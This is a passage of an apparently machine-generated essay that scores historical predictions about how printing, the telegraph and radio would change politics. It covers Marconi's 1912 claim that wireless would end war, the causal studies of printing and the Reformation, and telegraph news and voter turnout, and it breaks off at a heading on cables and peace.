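# The track record of predictions about how communication technologies would change politics

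## How a past prediction about media and politics can be scored

Since the invention of printing, people have predicted how each major new communication technology would change government, elections, war and freedom. *Why Predictions Matter* (Anderson, 2005) lists the printing press, radio and television as inventions that prompted forecasts from commentators, researchers, entrepreneurs and politicians. Some expected liberty or peace, others expected demagogues, and a few thought existing parties and governments would take over the new medium and carry on much as before. Enough time has passed to check most of these predictions.

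As with earlier technologies, people now predict that artificial intelligence will swing elections, strengthen dictators, or give every citizen advice that only the rich could buy. Most of these predictions are too recent to check. But if one way of reasoning did better than another at predicting the political effects of the telegraph and television, that is some reason to trust it more on AI. Finding out requires a way to tell good predictions from bad ones, and old predictions are surprisingly hard to score.

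"Prediction" here means a statement, made before anyone knew the outcome, about what a technology would do to politics.

### Levels of claim and ways of reasoning

Some predictions stay close to the machine and others reach a long way from it. Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor who turned radio waves into a working telegraph, managed the whole range in a single interview, which the journalist Ivan Narodny (1912) published as *Marconi's Plans for the World*. It supplies an example for each of four levels of claim:

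1. Cost and reach. Marconi said that a word sent by cable cost 25 cents and that he could send one for two or three.
2. Political practice, such as campaigning, news and regulation. Marconi expected power to travel by radio wave, and he expected municipalities to keep a record of every receiver.
3. Who takes part and who holds power. He thought governments would come to own all energy, and that this would sweep away the corporations that then controlled it.
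4. Type of government, war and peace. He foresaw a "semi-socialistic" state and the end of war.

The levels should be scored separately because some are harder to predict than others. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that people were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. Someone who predicts only prices will therefore look like a better forecaster than someone who writes about war, even if the two reason equally well.

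People also reach their predictions by different routes. Seven of them come up again and again (the examples in this table are invented):

| Way of reasoning | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from properties | Goes from a technical feature of the medium straight to a political result | "It crosses borders, so it favours peace." |
| Argument by analogy | Assumes that a new medium will do what an earlier one did | "Printing weakened the Church, so the internet will weaken the state." |
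| Trend extrapolation | Carries a measured trend forward in time | "The price of a call halves every ten years, so in twenty years it will be a quarter of today's." |
| Incentive analysis | Asks who will own, pay for, regulate and use the medium, and what each of them wants | "Advertisers pay for the stations, so the stations will prefer comedy to parliamentary debates." |
| Generalising from early users | Assumes that later users will behave like the first ones | "People online argue about policy, so everyone will once everyone is online." |
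| Continuity prediction | Expects existing powers to absorb the medium | "The big parties will buy the airtime and go on winning." |
| Expert survey | Puts the same question to many specialists | "We asked 200 political scientists, and 120 expect turnout to rise." |

Each method has known weaknesses. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American review of forecasting methods, warns that trend extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind the trend change. For analogies, it recommends having several experts each propose past cases and rate how similar they are to the one being forecast, which guards against choosing only the case that suits the argument. Expert surveys often use the Delphi method, in which specialists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. This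 stops a dominant personality from swaying the group, but some researchers think the pressure towards consensus suppresses useful dissent.

Predictions that nothing will change can be hard to beat. Lecture notes from Clemson University, drawing on the historian David Nye, describe a Harvard professor in the 1970s who outdid the weather bureau by forecasting each day that the weather would be the same as the day before. But this method misses every change in the weather, and changes are what people most want to know about.

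### Three questions and four marks

Scoring a prediction requires answering three questions. Was it definite enough to check? Did the change happen in the predicted direction, by about the predicted amount and at about the predicted time? Was the medium a cause of the change? The answers determine which of four marks the prediction receives.

| Answers | Mark |
|---|---|
| The change came, at roughly the predicted size and time, and good evidence makes the medium a cause | Held up |
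| The change went in the predicted direction, but its size or timing was well off, or the medium's share in it is still in dispute | Partly held up |
| The change did not come, went the other way, or came for reasons that had little to do with the medium | Failed |
| The wording is too vague, the evidence is missing, or the time has not run out | Cannot be scored |

When one sentence contains several claims, each claim gets its own score at its own level. A claim about the medium's own price or reach can be scored without testing whether the medium caused a change. A continuity prediction fails if the medium caused a large change that the predictor had ruled out. Predictions with no date should be allowed a few decades to come true, since by the Clemson notes' estimate a truly new technology often takes 10 to 25 years to come into wide use.

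This scheme has a precedent. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently mark each item on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "what were they thinking?"). Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that the experts were close to unanimous on items with a plain meaning, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, but split on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". So even with eight judges, vague wording makes a mark less reliable. Albright's judges had to decide only whether an invention existed, whereas anyone scoring a political prediction must also decide whether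 the technology caused the change.

### A worked example: Marconi and the end of war

In an interview published in *Technical World Magazine* in October 1912, Marconi told Narodny, "The coming of the wireless era will make war impossible ..." Some of the phrasing may be Narodny's, since the words come only through him, and he was an émigré from the Russian Empire who had campaigned for revolution there and also wrote science fiction.

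Modern writers usually quote Marconi's sentence as a remark about communication. Logan, in *Marconi Hoped the Wireless Telegraph Would Make War 'Ridiculous,' Was Adorable*, mentions Marconi's hopes for wireless power but blames his error mostly on the idea that people who can talk will not fight. Tom Vanderbilt, in an essay excerpted in Afflictor's *The Coming Of The Wireless Era Will Make War Impossible*, uses the line as a standard example of naive prediction and adds that a war that killed nine million Europeans began two years later.

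Marconi used "wireless era" to mean much more than wireless communication. He said that within two generations the world would have wireless telegraphs and telephones, and also wireless transmission of all power, wireless heating and light, and "wireless fertilizing of fields". Governments would own the generating stations, and as a result railways, ships and factories would become publicly owned. Readers at the time understood the term this way. The Taranaki Daily News in New Zealand summarised the interview in November 1912 in an article, Papers Past's *Marconi as a Prophet* (1912), that is nearly all about cheap power and state ownership, with one sentence on war.

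This is a level 4 claim, about war and peace, and Marconi reached it by an argument from properties. He went from what radio waves could carry to the end of war, and his only explanation was the word "ridiculous". The missing step may be that nations with nearly free energy have less to fight over, but he did not say so.

Marconi's 1912 prediction that the wireless era would make war impossible is definite enough to check, and its deadline of two generations ran out in about 1970. It can be scored even though the wireless era he described never arrived, since nobody heats cities or fertilises fields by radio. Had he said only that war would end if that era arrived, the verdict would have to be "cannot be scored". But he said that all this would happen, "as it surely will be", so he can be scored on both the arrival of the wireless era and the end of war.

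The change Marconi predicted did not come, since the years to 1970 included two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The outbreak of war in 1914 does not settle the matter on its own, although Vanderbilt's version suggests it does, because Marconi had allowed two generations. It does count against the popular version, in which wireless messages bring peace. Tworek (2014), in *Wireless Telegraphy*, describes how German forces intercepted Russian wireless traffic and learned of Russian tactics at the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914. By July 1918 the Allies were using wireless at Le Hamel, in France, to coordinate tanks, infantry, artillery and observers in aircraft.

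If a predicted peace never came, a scorer doesn't need to ask whether the medium was a cause. They can mark the prediction that wireless would bring peace as wrong without showing that wireless made war worse, even though historians still debate how much it affected the course of the First World War.

Marconi's prediction scores as "failed" on either reading, but for different reasons. In his own version, the technological part was wrong, so the political part was never tested. The prediction is therefore poor evidence on whether better communication prevents war, although people generally quote it for that purpose.

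In a 1912 interview, Marconi predicted that wireless would make war ridiculous. Analyzing incentives would have led him to a better prediction, and he had the facts to do it, since armed forces were among the most eager customers for wireless and were buying it for use in war. According to Marconi Heritage's *The Marconi Company*, the British War Office and Admiralty watched his earliest demonstrations, and the Italian Navy was the first to test and buy his system. The Italian army chose his equipment for its field trials in 1903, according to *The Secret War in the Italian front in WWI (1915-1918)*. Tworek notes that all ninety German warships carried wireless by 1909. In 1912, the retired British admiral Sir John Fisher called wireless "the pith and marrow of war".

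Marconi later came close to scoring his own prediction. According to Raboy's *Marconi* (2016), he joined the Italian army in 1915, and in June 1918 he added a handwritten note to his typed speech for a conference in London. He wrote that people had generally believed the progress of science "inevitably meant peace", but "that notion has failed", and he blamed Germany.

### Separating the medium from everything else

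The question of cause does not arise in Marconi's case because the predicted change never happened. When a predicted change does happen, cause is the hardest of the three questions to answer. If someone predicts that radio will lower election turnout, and turnout falls after radio arrives, radio may have caused the fall, but so may a dull campaign, a recession or a change in the voting rules.

A natural experiment can help score a prediction by comparing places that got a medium earlier or later for reasons unrelated to politics. In a hypothetical country, hills block the signal from the first transmitter, so ten towns get radio in 1930 and ten others don't get it until 1936.

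| Average turnout | 1928 election | 1932 election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten towns with radio from 1930 | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Ten towns without radio until 1936 | 68% | 67% | −1 point |

Radio's estimated effect on turnout is the change in towns with radio minus the change in towns without it: (66 − 70) − (67 − 68) = −3 points. The 4-point fall in towns with radio overstates the effect, because turnout also fell by 1 point in towns without radio, so other things must have lowered it by about that much everywhere. The 1-point gap between the two groups in 1932 understates the effect, because turnout in the towns with radio started 2 points higher.

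This comparison assumes that turnout in the two groups would have moved in step without radio. Researchers can partly test that by checking whether it rose and fell together before 1930. They can also check whether turnout in the second group fell after 1936, as it should have if radio caused the first group's fall. They also need to examine why some places got radio first. Hills are a good reason for the difference, but if the broadcaster had started with the fastest-growing towns, the 3 points might reflect the effect of growth instead.

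A comparison between towns also misses changes that affect both groups of towns alike. For example, politicians who know that half the country is listening may change their speeches for the whole country. For level 4 claims there is often nothing to compare, just as there was no Europe without wireless to compare with the Europe of 1914. Scores at that level therefore depend far more on historians' judgement than scores for turnout or audiences do.

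### What distorts the record

The predictions that survive are unrepresentative, because failures make better stories than correct but dull forecasts, such as that telegrams would get cheaper. Careful scoring does little to fix this. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026), for example, retells how William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876, and remarks that few things amuse us more than our ancestors' failure to see what was coming.

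A scorer has to establish a prediction's original wording and source before scoring it, because people like failed predictions enough to invent them. A much-quoted Western Union memo that dismisses the telephone as worthless is a fabrication. Wondermark's *True Stuff* describes a search of newspapers from 1876 to 1900 and documents up to 1950 that found no trace of it. The memo's supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railroad lawyer in 1876, not the president of Western Union.

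It is easy to select examples that make forecasting look either good or bad. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that people who think long-range forecasting can work list a few forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it cannot work list a few disasters.

A subtler problem is that hindsight makes whatever happened look obvious. Tworek finds that in 1914 armies were as sceptical about wireless as navies were keen, because the sets were heavy and unreliable and the enemy could listen in. Marconi's failure to see wireless as a weapon therefore looks more foolish after 1918 than it would have at the time. It is fairer to compare a prediction with what a well-informed person would have said when it was made, which Muehlhauser calls a baseline. This could be a poll from the same year or a continuation of the existing trend. Such baselines seldom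 exist for old predictions. The Fisher quotation and the navies' purchases are a rough substitute in Marconi's case, but many other predictions lack even that, so a prediction may be marked "held up" for stating what everybody already knew.

Vague forecasters score well because nobody can show that they were wrong. Muehlhauser compares a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The second forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Few forecasters said how sure they were, and the scoring here doesn't account for it. Forecasters who were right half the time get the same score whether they claimed 90% certainty or even odds, although only those who claimed even odds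 judged their accuracy correctly.

Some predictions also change what happens. The Clemson notes describe predictions as stories told to get others to act, for instance to buy a product, and add that those who hope to profit from a technology often make the most misleading forecasts. Marconi, who hoped to profit from his system, said in the same interview that the world's cables and land wires would become useless once it succeeded, which is the kind of remark that moves investors. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If a writer warns that one party will capture the radio stations, and parliament passes a law that prevents it, the writer was not exactly wrong. Such a warning is marked "cannot be scored", but only where there is evidence that people acted on it, because otherwise any failed warning could be excused as having prevented the outcome.

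The predictions marked in the following sections are a selected sample. They come mostly from well-known people whose words survive in print, often because a historian found them worth quoting, and they lean towards cases where somebody has studied the outcome. The share that held up therefore does not estimate the share of all such predictions that held up, and a gap of one or two marks between ways of reasoning means nothing. Elon University calls even its collection of more than 4,000 early internet predictions "only a sample". The marks were also not given by eight independent judges, as Albright's were. The sample can still show where a given kind of argument failed, and whether it failed in the same place when the medium was different.

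## Printing, from the 1450s to the French Revolution

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, on the Rhine, in about 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 282 European cities, according to Norman (2021), in *Are we living through a media revolution?* Estimates of what they had printed by then run from nearly eight million books, the figure in Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, to the 20 million volumes given in Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?*

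People often commented on printing but made few predictions about it. Bishops praised the press, a friar cursed it and popes regulated it. Most of them were thinking about religion, which was political in a way it no longer is in most of Europe. When a city changed its church, it usually stripped the priests of their privileges and took the Church's property.

### What churchmen hoped and feared

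In 1468 Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, the bishop of Aleria in Corsica, called printing a "holy art". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, he did so because books were now cheap enough for even the poorest to build a library, and learning would be open to all. The Church acted on the same view. Italy's first press was in a monastery at Subiaco, and Rubin describes the Church as one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered liturgical books, indulgences (documents promising reduced punishment for sin) and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

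Bussi was right about the price of books. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold, in a summary of their research for LSE, report that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or roughly 90% over a hundred years. Part of the fall came from books becoming plainer, but even after adjusting for content and format, prices fell by 1.7% a year, or about 80% over a century. Learning spread more slowly. Most people still could not read in the early 1500s, and the large rises in literacy came in later centuries, mainly in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden.

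Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar in Venice who copied manuscripts himself, objected to cheap books. Sometime between August 1473 and December 1474, he wrote to the Doge, the city's head of state, asking him to ban printing. He complained that printers were drunken foreigners who put scribes out of work, and that their books were full of mistakes. He had a point about the mistakes. A very poor edition of Ovid had come out in Bologna two years earlier, and because it was the first in print, readers preferred it to a much better one published in Rome a few months later.

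His letter also contains something close to a forecast. Ordinary people had relied on priests to explain the Bible, but printers were now selling it in crude Italian translations. De Strata expected the ignorant to start interpreting it for themselves and to drift away from the Church's teaching. He reasoned from the printers' incentives rather than from the technology. They wanted money and would therefore print whatever sold.

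The Doge did not ban printing. Venice left the trade almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed Andrea Navagero to check books, and Primary Sources on Copyright notes that even he was mainly concerned with the quality of the texts. One resident complained that booksellers by then were thrusting armfuls of cheap books at passers-by "like cats in a bag," according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*. Half a century after de Strata's letter, millions of Europeans did leave the Church, and printed books and pamphlets helped them do it, but few of them were Venetians. Venice stayed Catholic, even though it had produced about one in seven of all the books printed in Europe by 1500, twice as many as Paris.

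Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, made a prediction about the durability of printed books rather than their political effects. In a 1492 tract in praise of scribes, which he had printed, he argued that writing on parchment would last a thousand years and that a printed paper book would last two hundred at best. He was wrong, since paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible are now more than 550 years old.

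The popes wanted to keep the press but control it. Church authorities were already worrying in 1471 about what literate parishioners might read. In 1487 Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval before they published, and in 1515 Leo X repeated the order for all Christendom, with excommunication for printers who disobeyed. Both popes evidently assumed that bishops could enforce the rule, though neither made a prediction. In Spain and Italy, bishops, inquisitors and rulers largely enforced it over the following century. In the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, power was split among hundreds of princes, bishops and self-governing cities, and a text banned in one city could be published in the next. Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated his complaints against the Church in 1517, two years after Leo's order.

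### How much of the Reformation printing explains

Luther wrote 30 works between 1517 and 1520, and they sold more than 300,000 copies. Rubin, citing a modern history, quotes him calling printing God's greatest gift. The movement's pamphlets were typically about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide, and literate people read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Printers rarely shipped them far, because transport was expensive and no copyright law stopped a printer in the next town from making his own edition. A town with its own press therefore had much better access to Luther's ideas than a town without one.

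Some towns had a press by 1500 and others did not, so historians can compare the two groups. Across Europe, cities with a press were, if anything, slightly less likely to turn Protestant. But printers had gone to large towns with bishops and universities because their customers were there, and the Church was strong in those towns. The simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of the press with the effect of a strong Church.

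Rubin, an economist, dealt with this in two ways. He first adjusted for things he could measure, such as population, the presence of a bishop or university, self-government, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. He then tried to get round the things he could not measure, such as how many people in a town could read before printing arrived, by using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's partners and apprentices kept the method of casting type a near-secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, and two otherwise similar towns could differ in 1500 mainly because one was nearer. The calculation has two steps:

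1. Predict from distance to Mainz, along with the measured characteristics, how likely each city was to have a press by 1500.
2. Compare that predicted likelihood, instead of the actual presses, with the city's religion in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

Distance from Mainz is what economists call an instrument. The method works only if being close to Mainz made a town more Protestant solely through the press.

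| Extra likelihood that a city with a press by 1500 was Protestant | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for measured characteristics | No clear effect | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Using distance from Mainz as well | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |

The final version, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600.

The gap between the two rows is uncomfortably large. Rubin attributes it to towns where the Church was influential, which attracted presses but also resisted Luther, hiding much of the effect in the first row. That is plausible, but the resistance would have to be strong to explain a difference between 9 points and 44. When he used a different statistical technique on the same data, the estimate for 1600 was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for earlier dates are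 more reliable, and the general pattern is consistent with presses mattering most at the start and less later, as more towns acquired them and princes and Catholic reformers intervened.

The estimates also leave out Italy (including Venice), Spain, England and Scandinavia, because in each country all the cities ended up with the same religion, leaving nothing to compare. They therefore describe the effect of a press only where cities could adopt different religions, mostly in the Holy Roman Empire.

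Dittmar and Seabold found that towns with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation went on to produce more Protestant works, even after adjusting for how much and what kind of material the towns had printed before. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) reprints their account of this result. The study covers more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Dittmar and Seabold identified firms in central Europe from the printers' names inside books and from biographical dictionaries, and used the wording of titles to classify religious works as more Protestant or more Catholic.

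Towns with many printers might already have been livelier and more open to new ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, used printers' deaths to test whether competition itself affected content. A master printer's death was unrelated to his neighbours' religious views, but it could break up a local cartel and let newcomers enter the market. The relationship between competition and content held up in this test. They also found that towns with more competition, where Protestant ideas spread most, were more likely to pass laws setting up public schooling and welfare. In another part of the research, one additional printing firm cut a town's book prices by 25%.

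These results are most relevant to de Strata's letter. He said that printers competing for money would sell whatever people would buy, and that religious authority would suffer. Half a century later, competition between profit-seeking printers did help to spread heresy.

By 1650 printers had also issued 28 editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for finding and trying witches that the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487 with a papal endorsement. In 553 Central European cities, the odds of a city holding its first witch trial in a given year were about 30% higher after a decade with many editions (2.8) than after one with an average number (1.1). This is weaker evidence than Rubin's or Dittmar and Seabold's, because the number of recent editions was the same for every city in any one year. The comparison is therefore between periods, and anything else that changed between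 them could be responsible. Cities nearer to the place of printing were no more likely to hold trials, though this may not mean much because books travel. A city's trading links with other well-connected cities were a far stronger predictor.

Even with those doubts, witch-hunting fits poorly with the expectation that print would spread reason, because the magistrates who took it up were often educated men following a manual.

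### Eisenstein and Johns

Historians have argued for decades over whether it makes sense to say that the press did any of this. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the book in 1958, refused to revive what they called "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Elizabeth Eisenstein took the opposite side in 1979, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. In the *Afterword* (2012) to a shorter version of that book, she recalls that her college history courses had left printing out entirely, and that the newest machine she had in mind while writing was the photocopier. (Readers later took her book as a guide to the internet.)

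Eisenstein's central idea was fixity. Scribes introduce new errors each time they copy a text, so knowledge decays. A printer makes hundreds of near-identical copies, so readers in distant towns can compare the same page and the printer can correct errors in the next edition. On her account, this let scholars build on each other's work and made Luther's protest permanent, while earlier protests had faded or stayed local.

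Adrian Johns attacked this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were not fixed. Pirates reprinted them without permission, printers changed texts halfway through a run, and buyers often could not tell whether to trust what they read. Books became reliable later, because booksellers' guilds policed their members and learned societies vouched for particular books and authors. If those people had acted differently, the same machine would have had different effects. The Bologna Ovid is a small example of what he meant.

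The disagreement is partly about which property of printing mattered. Johns also argued that copying by hand persisted for well over a century after Gutenberg. Rubin replies that this does not weaken his argument, which requires only that printing was fast and cheap, since even a pamphlet full of misprints could convert a town.

The measurements support Eisenstein's view that presses changed something. If distance from Mainz is a valid instrument, printing made some German cities Protestant that would otherwise have stayed Catholic, at least in the first decades. The evidence on what made the difference somewhat supports Johns, because towns with the same machine printed different books depending on how many firms were competing and whether anyone could stop them. Dittmar and Seabold themselves conclude that competition and market structure shaped changes that people usually credit to the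 technology alone. None of this evidence tests fixity, which concerns what happened to knowledge over centuries, or shows what the press did in a country where one ruler decided religion for everybody.

### From Foxe to Condorcet

The boldest predictions about printing came after the Reformation, from people who thought they had already seen what it could do.

John Foxe was an English Protestant whose *Acts and Monuments*, a history of martyrs, first appeared in English in 1563. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* says he spoke for many Protestants in treating the press as a gift from God. He wrote that God fought for his church with printing and reading, not the sword. He compared every press in the world to a fort facing the pope's castle in Rome, and predicted that either the pope would have to abolish knowledge and printing or printing would eventually root him out.

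The papacy survived without abolishing printing, contrary to Foxe's prediction, and censored it where it could. Protestants had been gaining ground for about half a century when Foxe wrote, but those gains can't count towards his prediction. Afterwards, Catholicism mostly recovered. Rulers brought many Austrian cities back to the old faith before 1600, and Bohemia followed in the 1620s. Foxe wrongly treated the press as belonging to one side. Catholics printed too, and Rubin allows that this may have helped keep some towns loyal. The two sides also still fought with the sword. France had wars of religion from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 as a religious conflict within the Empire, killed millions.

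The English tract *Macaria*, published in 1641, contains what may be the first fully political prediction about a communication technology. It describes an imaginary well-run kingdom, and scholars now generally credit it to Gabriel Plattes, a writer on farming and mining. Plattes wrote that printing would spread so much knowledge that common people, knowing their rights and liberties, would refuse to be ruled by oppression, and that all kingdoms would gradually become like his imaginary one.

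Events in England soon seemed to support his prediction. In the summer of 1641 Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber, which ended the system that had controlled English printing. Thousands of pamphlets followed, then a civil war and, in 1649, the execution of the king. But Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, once it was the government under attack, and England spent much of the 1650s under military rule. Elsewhere in Europe kings were getting stronger. Denmark's king became an absolute monarch in 1660, and Louis XIV tightly controlled France's many printers.

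Newspapers at first followed the same pattern. The earliest known printed weekly was published in Strasbourg in 1605, and governments soon found the format useful. Cardinal Richelieu, France's chief minister, backed the *Gazette* from 1631, and it printed the news that suited him.

Sir William Berkeley, the governor of Virginia, shared Plattes's view of what printing does but thought the effect was bad. In 1671 he reported to London that he thanked God there were no free schools or printing in the colony, and hoped there would be none for a hundred years, because learning had brought disobedience and heresy into the world and printing had spread them. This was a hope, not a forecast. The lack of a press did not prevent revolt. Virginia still had none in 1676, when Nathaniel Bacon led a rebellion that burned down Jamestown, the colony's capital. A lasting press arrived in about 1730, some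 sixty years after Berkeley's report.

English press licensing ended in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew the licensing law. Its stated objections were mostly practical ones, such as that the law gave the booksellers' guild a monopoly and held up imported books at the docks, and no grand prediction about print played a part. New newspapers appeared within months, and London had a daily by 1702. Ministers turned to libel prosecutions, subsidies for friendly papers and, from 1712, a tax on each copy. Someone in 1690 could have foreseen the end of licensing more easily by asking who profited from it and who was tired of its burdens than by thinking about the nature of print.

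The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from arrest by the revolutionary government. He died in custody, and the book came out in 1795. It divides history into ten stages, the eighth of which begins with the invention of printing. Condorcet thought that tyrants could no longer suppress knowledge, because a press in one free corner of the earth could supply everywhere else. He predicted that in the last stage, still to come, everyone would be free and have no master but their own reason.

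The point about a free corner was partly right. Presses in the Netherlands and Switzerland had supplied France with forbidden books for decades before the Revolution. But a ruler with enough police could greatly reduce the supply. Napoleon closed most of the Paris newspapers in 1800 and had cut them to four by 1811. By the 1820s, kings and censors were back in most of Europe.

### How the predictions score

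The five entries below are the statements about printing before 1800 that come closest to forecasts, though de Strata's and Bussi's are more like remarks about changes that were already starting. Most other statements from the period were not predictions, since Luther gave thanks for printing, Berkeley expressed a hope and the popes issued orders.

De Strata's prediction is rated "partly held up" because ordinary people did break with the Church with the help of print, but more in Germany than in the city he was warning. Foxe's failed because the Catholic Church was recovering ground in the decades after he wrote. Plattes's would rate higher if it covered only England, where Parliament had put legal limits on the king by 1689, but he wrote of all kingdoms. Condorcet's rating depends most on the time allowed. He gave no date, so his prediction gets a few decades, like the other undated ones.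 A scorer who allowed two centuries would probably say "partly held up", because far more people now live under elected governments and nobody can say how much of that is due to print.

| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussi, 1468: even the poorest can own books, and learning will be open to all | 1, cost and reach | Argument from properties | Partly held up |
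| De Strata, 1473–74: printers chasing profit will lead ordinary people to interpret the Bible for themselves and leave orthodoxy | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |
| Foxe, 1560s or soon after: unless the pope abolishes printing, it will root him out | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Plattes, 1641: people who learn their rights from print will not be ruled by oppression, in any kingdom | 4, type of government | Argument from properties | Failed |
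| Condorcet, 1795: with knowledge beyond tyrants' reach, all people will be free | 4, type of government | Argument from properties | Failed |

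## The telegraph and the telephone, from the 1830s to 1914

Americans began making predictions about the electric telegraph, which sends coded messages along a wire as pulses of current, before they had a line to use. Most people who made predictions about printing, by contrast, had known printed books all their lives. Samuel Morse showed his version of the telegraph to a committee of Congress in early 1838, and politicians were soon describing what it would do to the country. He opened his first line, between Washington and Baltimore, in May 1844.

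The excitement had a good reason, which Czitrom (1982), in *Media and the American Mind*, puts simply: until then, information had moved only as fast as the messenger who carried it. (France had chains of signalling towers from the 1790s, but they were useless in fog, and the government kept them mostly for itself.)

### One people

Francis O. J. Smith, a congressman from Maine, wrote the committee's report in April 1838. He expected the telegraph to bring a revolution "unsurpassed in moral grandeur" by any earlier discovery. Because messages would be almost instantaneous, he argued, space between the states would for practical purposes disappear, and each citizen would come close to being everywhere at once. He barely explained how the telegraph's speed would lead to these results. Smith also had a financial reason for enthusiasm that he did not disclose to Congress. He had agreed to become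 Morse's partner in return for a quarter of the American patent rights.

Congress took five years to give Morse $30,000 for a trial telegraph line. Before the House approved the money, members joked while debating an amendment to spend half of it on experiments in mesmerism, a forerunner of hypnosis.

Morse told Congress in 1838 that telegraph wires would make "one neighborhood of the whole country". Other Americans took up the idea because they worried about the country's size. Millions were moving west, and people had long argued that a republic could not survive over so large an area. In 1845 the House Ways and Means Committee, arguing for a line from Baltimore to New York, wrote that patriotic people had doubted whether citizens so far apart could exchange news and ideas as fully as self-government required. The committee said this doubt "can no longer exist".

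The committee was right in the literal sense, as the country had more than 23,000 miles of telegraph line by 1852. But others expected fast news to produce unity as well. Donald Mann, who edited the *American Telegraph Magazine* in 1852 and 1853, thought that telegraphed election returns and speeches were binding Americans together in sympathy and making them emphatically "one people".

Eleven states left the Union in 1860 and 1861. In April 1861 the Confederate secretary of war telegraphed his general at Charleston with orders to demand the surrender of Fort Sumter and attack if the garrison refused. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Six months after it began, the first telegraph line to California opened, and the state's chief justice used it to assure President Lincoln of California's loyalty.

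The telegraph did help hold the country together, but it did so by helping Lincoln and his generals direct the armies that defeated the South, not by the peaceful means Mann had in mind.

### Faster news and voters

James Gordon Bennett, the owner of the *New York Herald*, made a prediction in the 1840s that is easier to test. He wrote that fast news of great events would make "the masses of the community" more interested in public affairs. He also predicted that the whole nation would receive the same ideas at the same moment, and so share one feeling and one impulse. Bennett was the telegraph's biggest customer among newspaper owners, and boasted of printing 79,000 words of telegraphed news in the first week of 1848, at a cost of $12,381.

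The economist Tianyi Wang has tested whether telegraphed news raised turnout in the presidential elections from 1840 to 1852. Only big-city dailies could afford telegraphed news, and small-town weeklies copied it from them. The post office carried the dailies to the weeklies' editors for free. A county's access to fresh news from Washington therefore depended on its distance from the nearest city whose daily had a telegraph connection to the capital. Wang calls this the county's effective distance to Washington. Before the telegraph, it was the distance to Washington itself.

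Fayette, Missouri, shows why this is useful, because its voters got faster news for reasons that had little to do with the town. Fayette had no telegraph line in those years, but its weekly, *The Boon's Lick Times*, got Washington news ten days sooner in 1848 than in 1847 because the wires had reached St Louis, 120 miles away.

Wang followed each county from election to election and compared counties in the same state whose effective distance had fallen by different amounts. Each 100-mile reduction raised presidential turnout by about 1.2 percentage points. A reduction of one standard deviation, about 260 miles, raised it by 3.2 points.

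Telegraph companies built lines towards prosperous, growing places, where turnout might have risen anyway. But between 1840 and 1844, turnout in the counties that later gained most from the telegraph followed a similar trend to turnout elsewhere. The effect also remained when Wang accounted for railways, and when the comparison covered only counties more than 50 miles from any telegraph line. In elections to the House of Representatives, the estimated effect was close to zero until Wang dropped counties where a major party or the leading third party had run for president but not for the House. It was then similar to the effect in presidential elections.

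This is good evidence for the first half of Bennett's prediction, at least if voting is a fair measure of interest in public affairs. It gives much weaker support to the second half. Telegraphed news did not change the parties' shares of the vote, and Wang found no change in how congressmen voted. A comparison of 102 small-town weeklies showed that better access to Washington news led editors to print more about Congress, the president and the sectional quarrel over slavery. People in Georgia and Massachusetts could now read the same dispatch about slavery within days of each other, but they had no reason to agree about it.

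### Peace by cable

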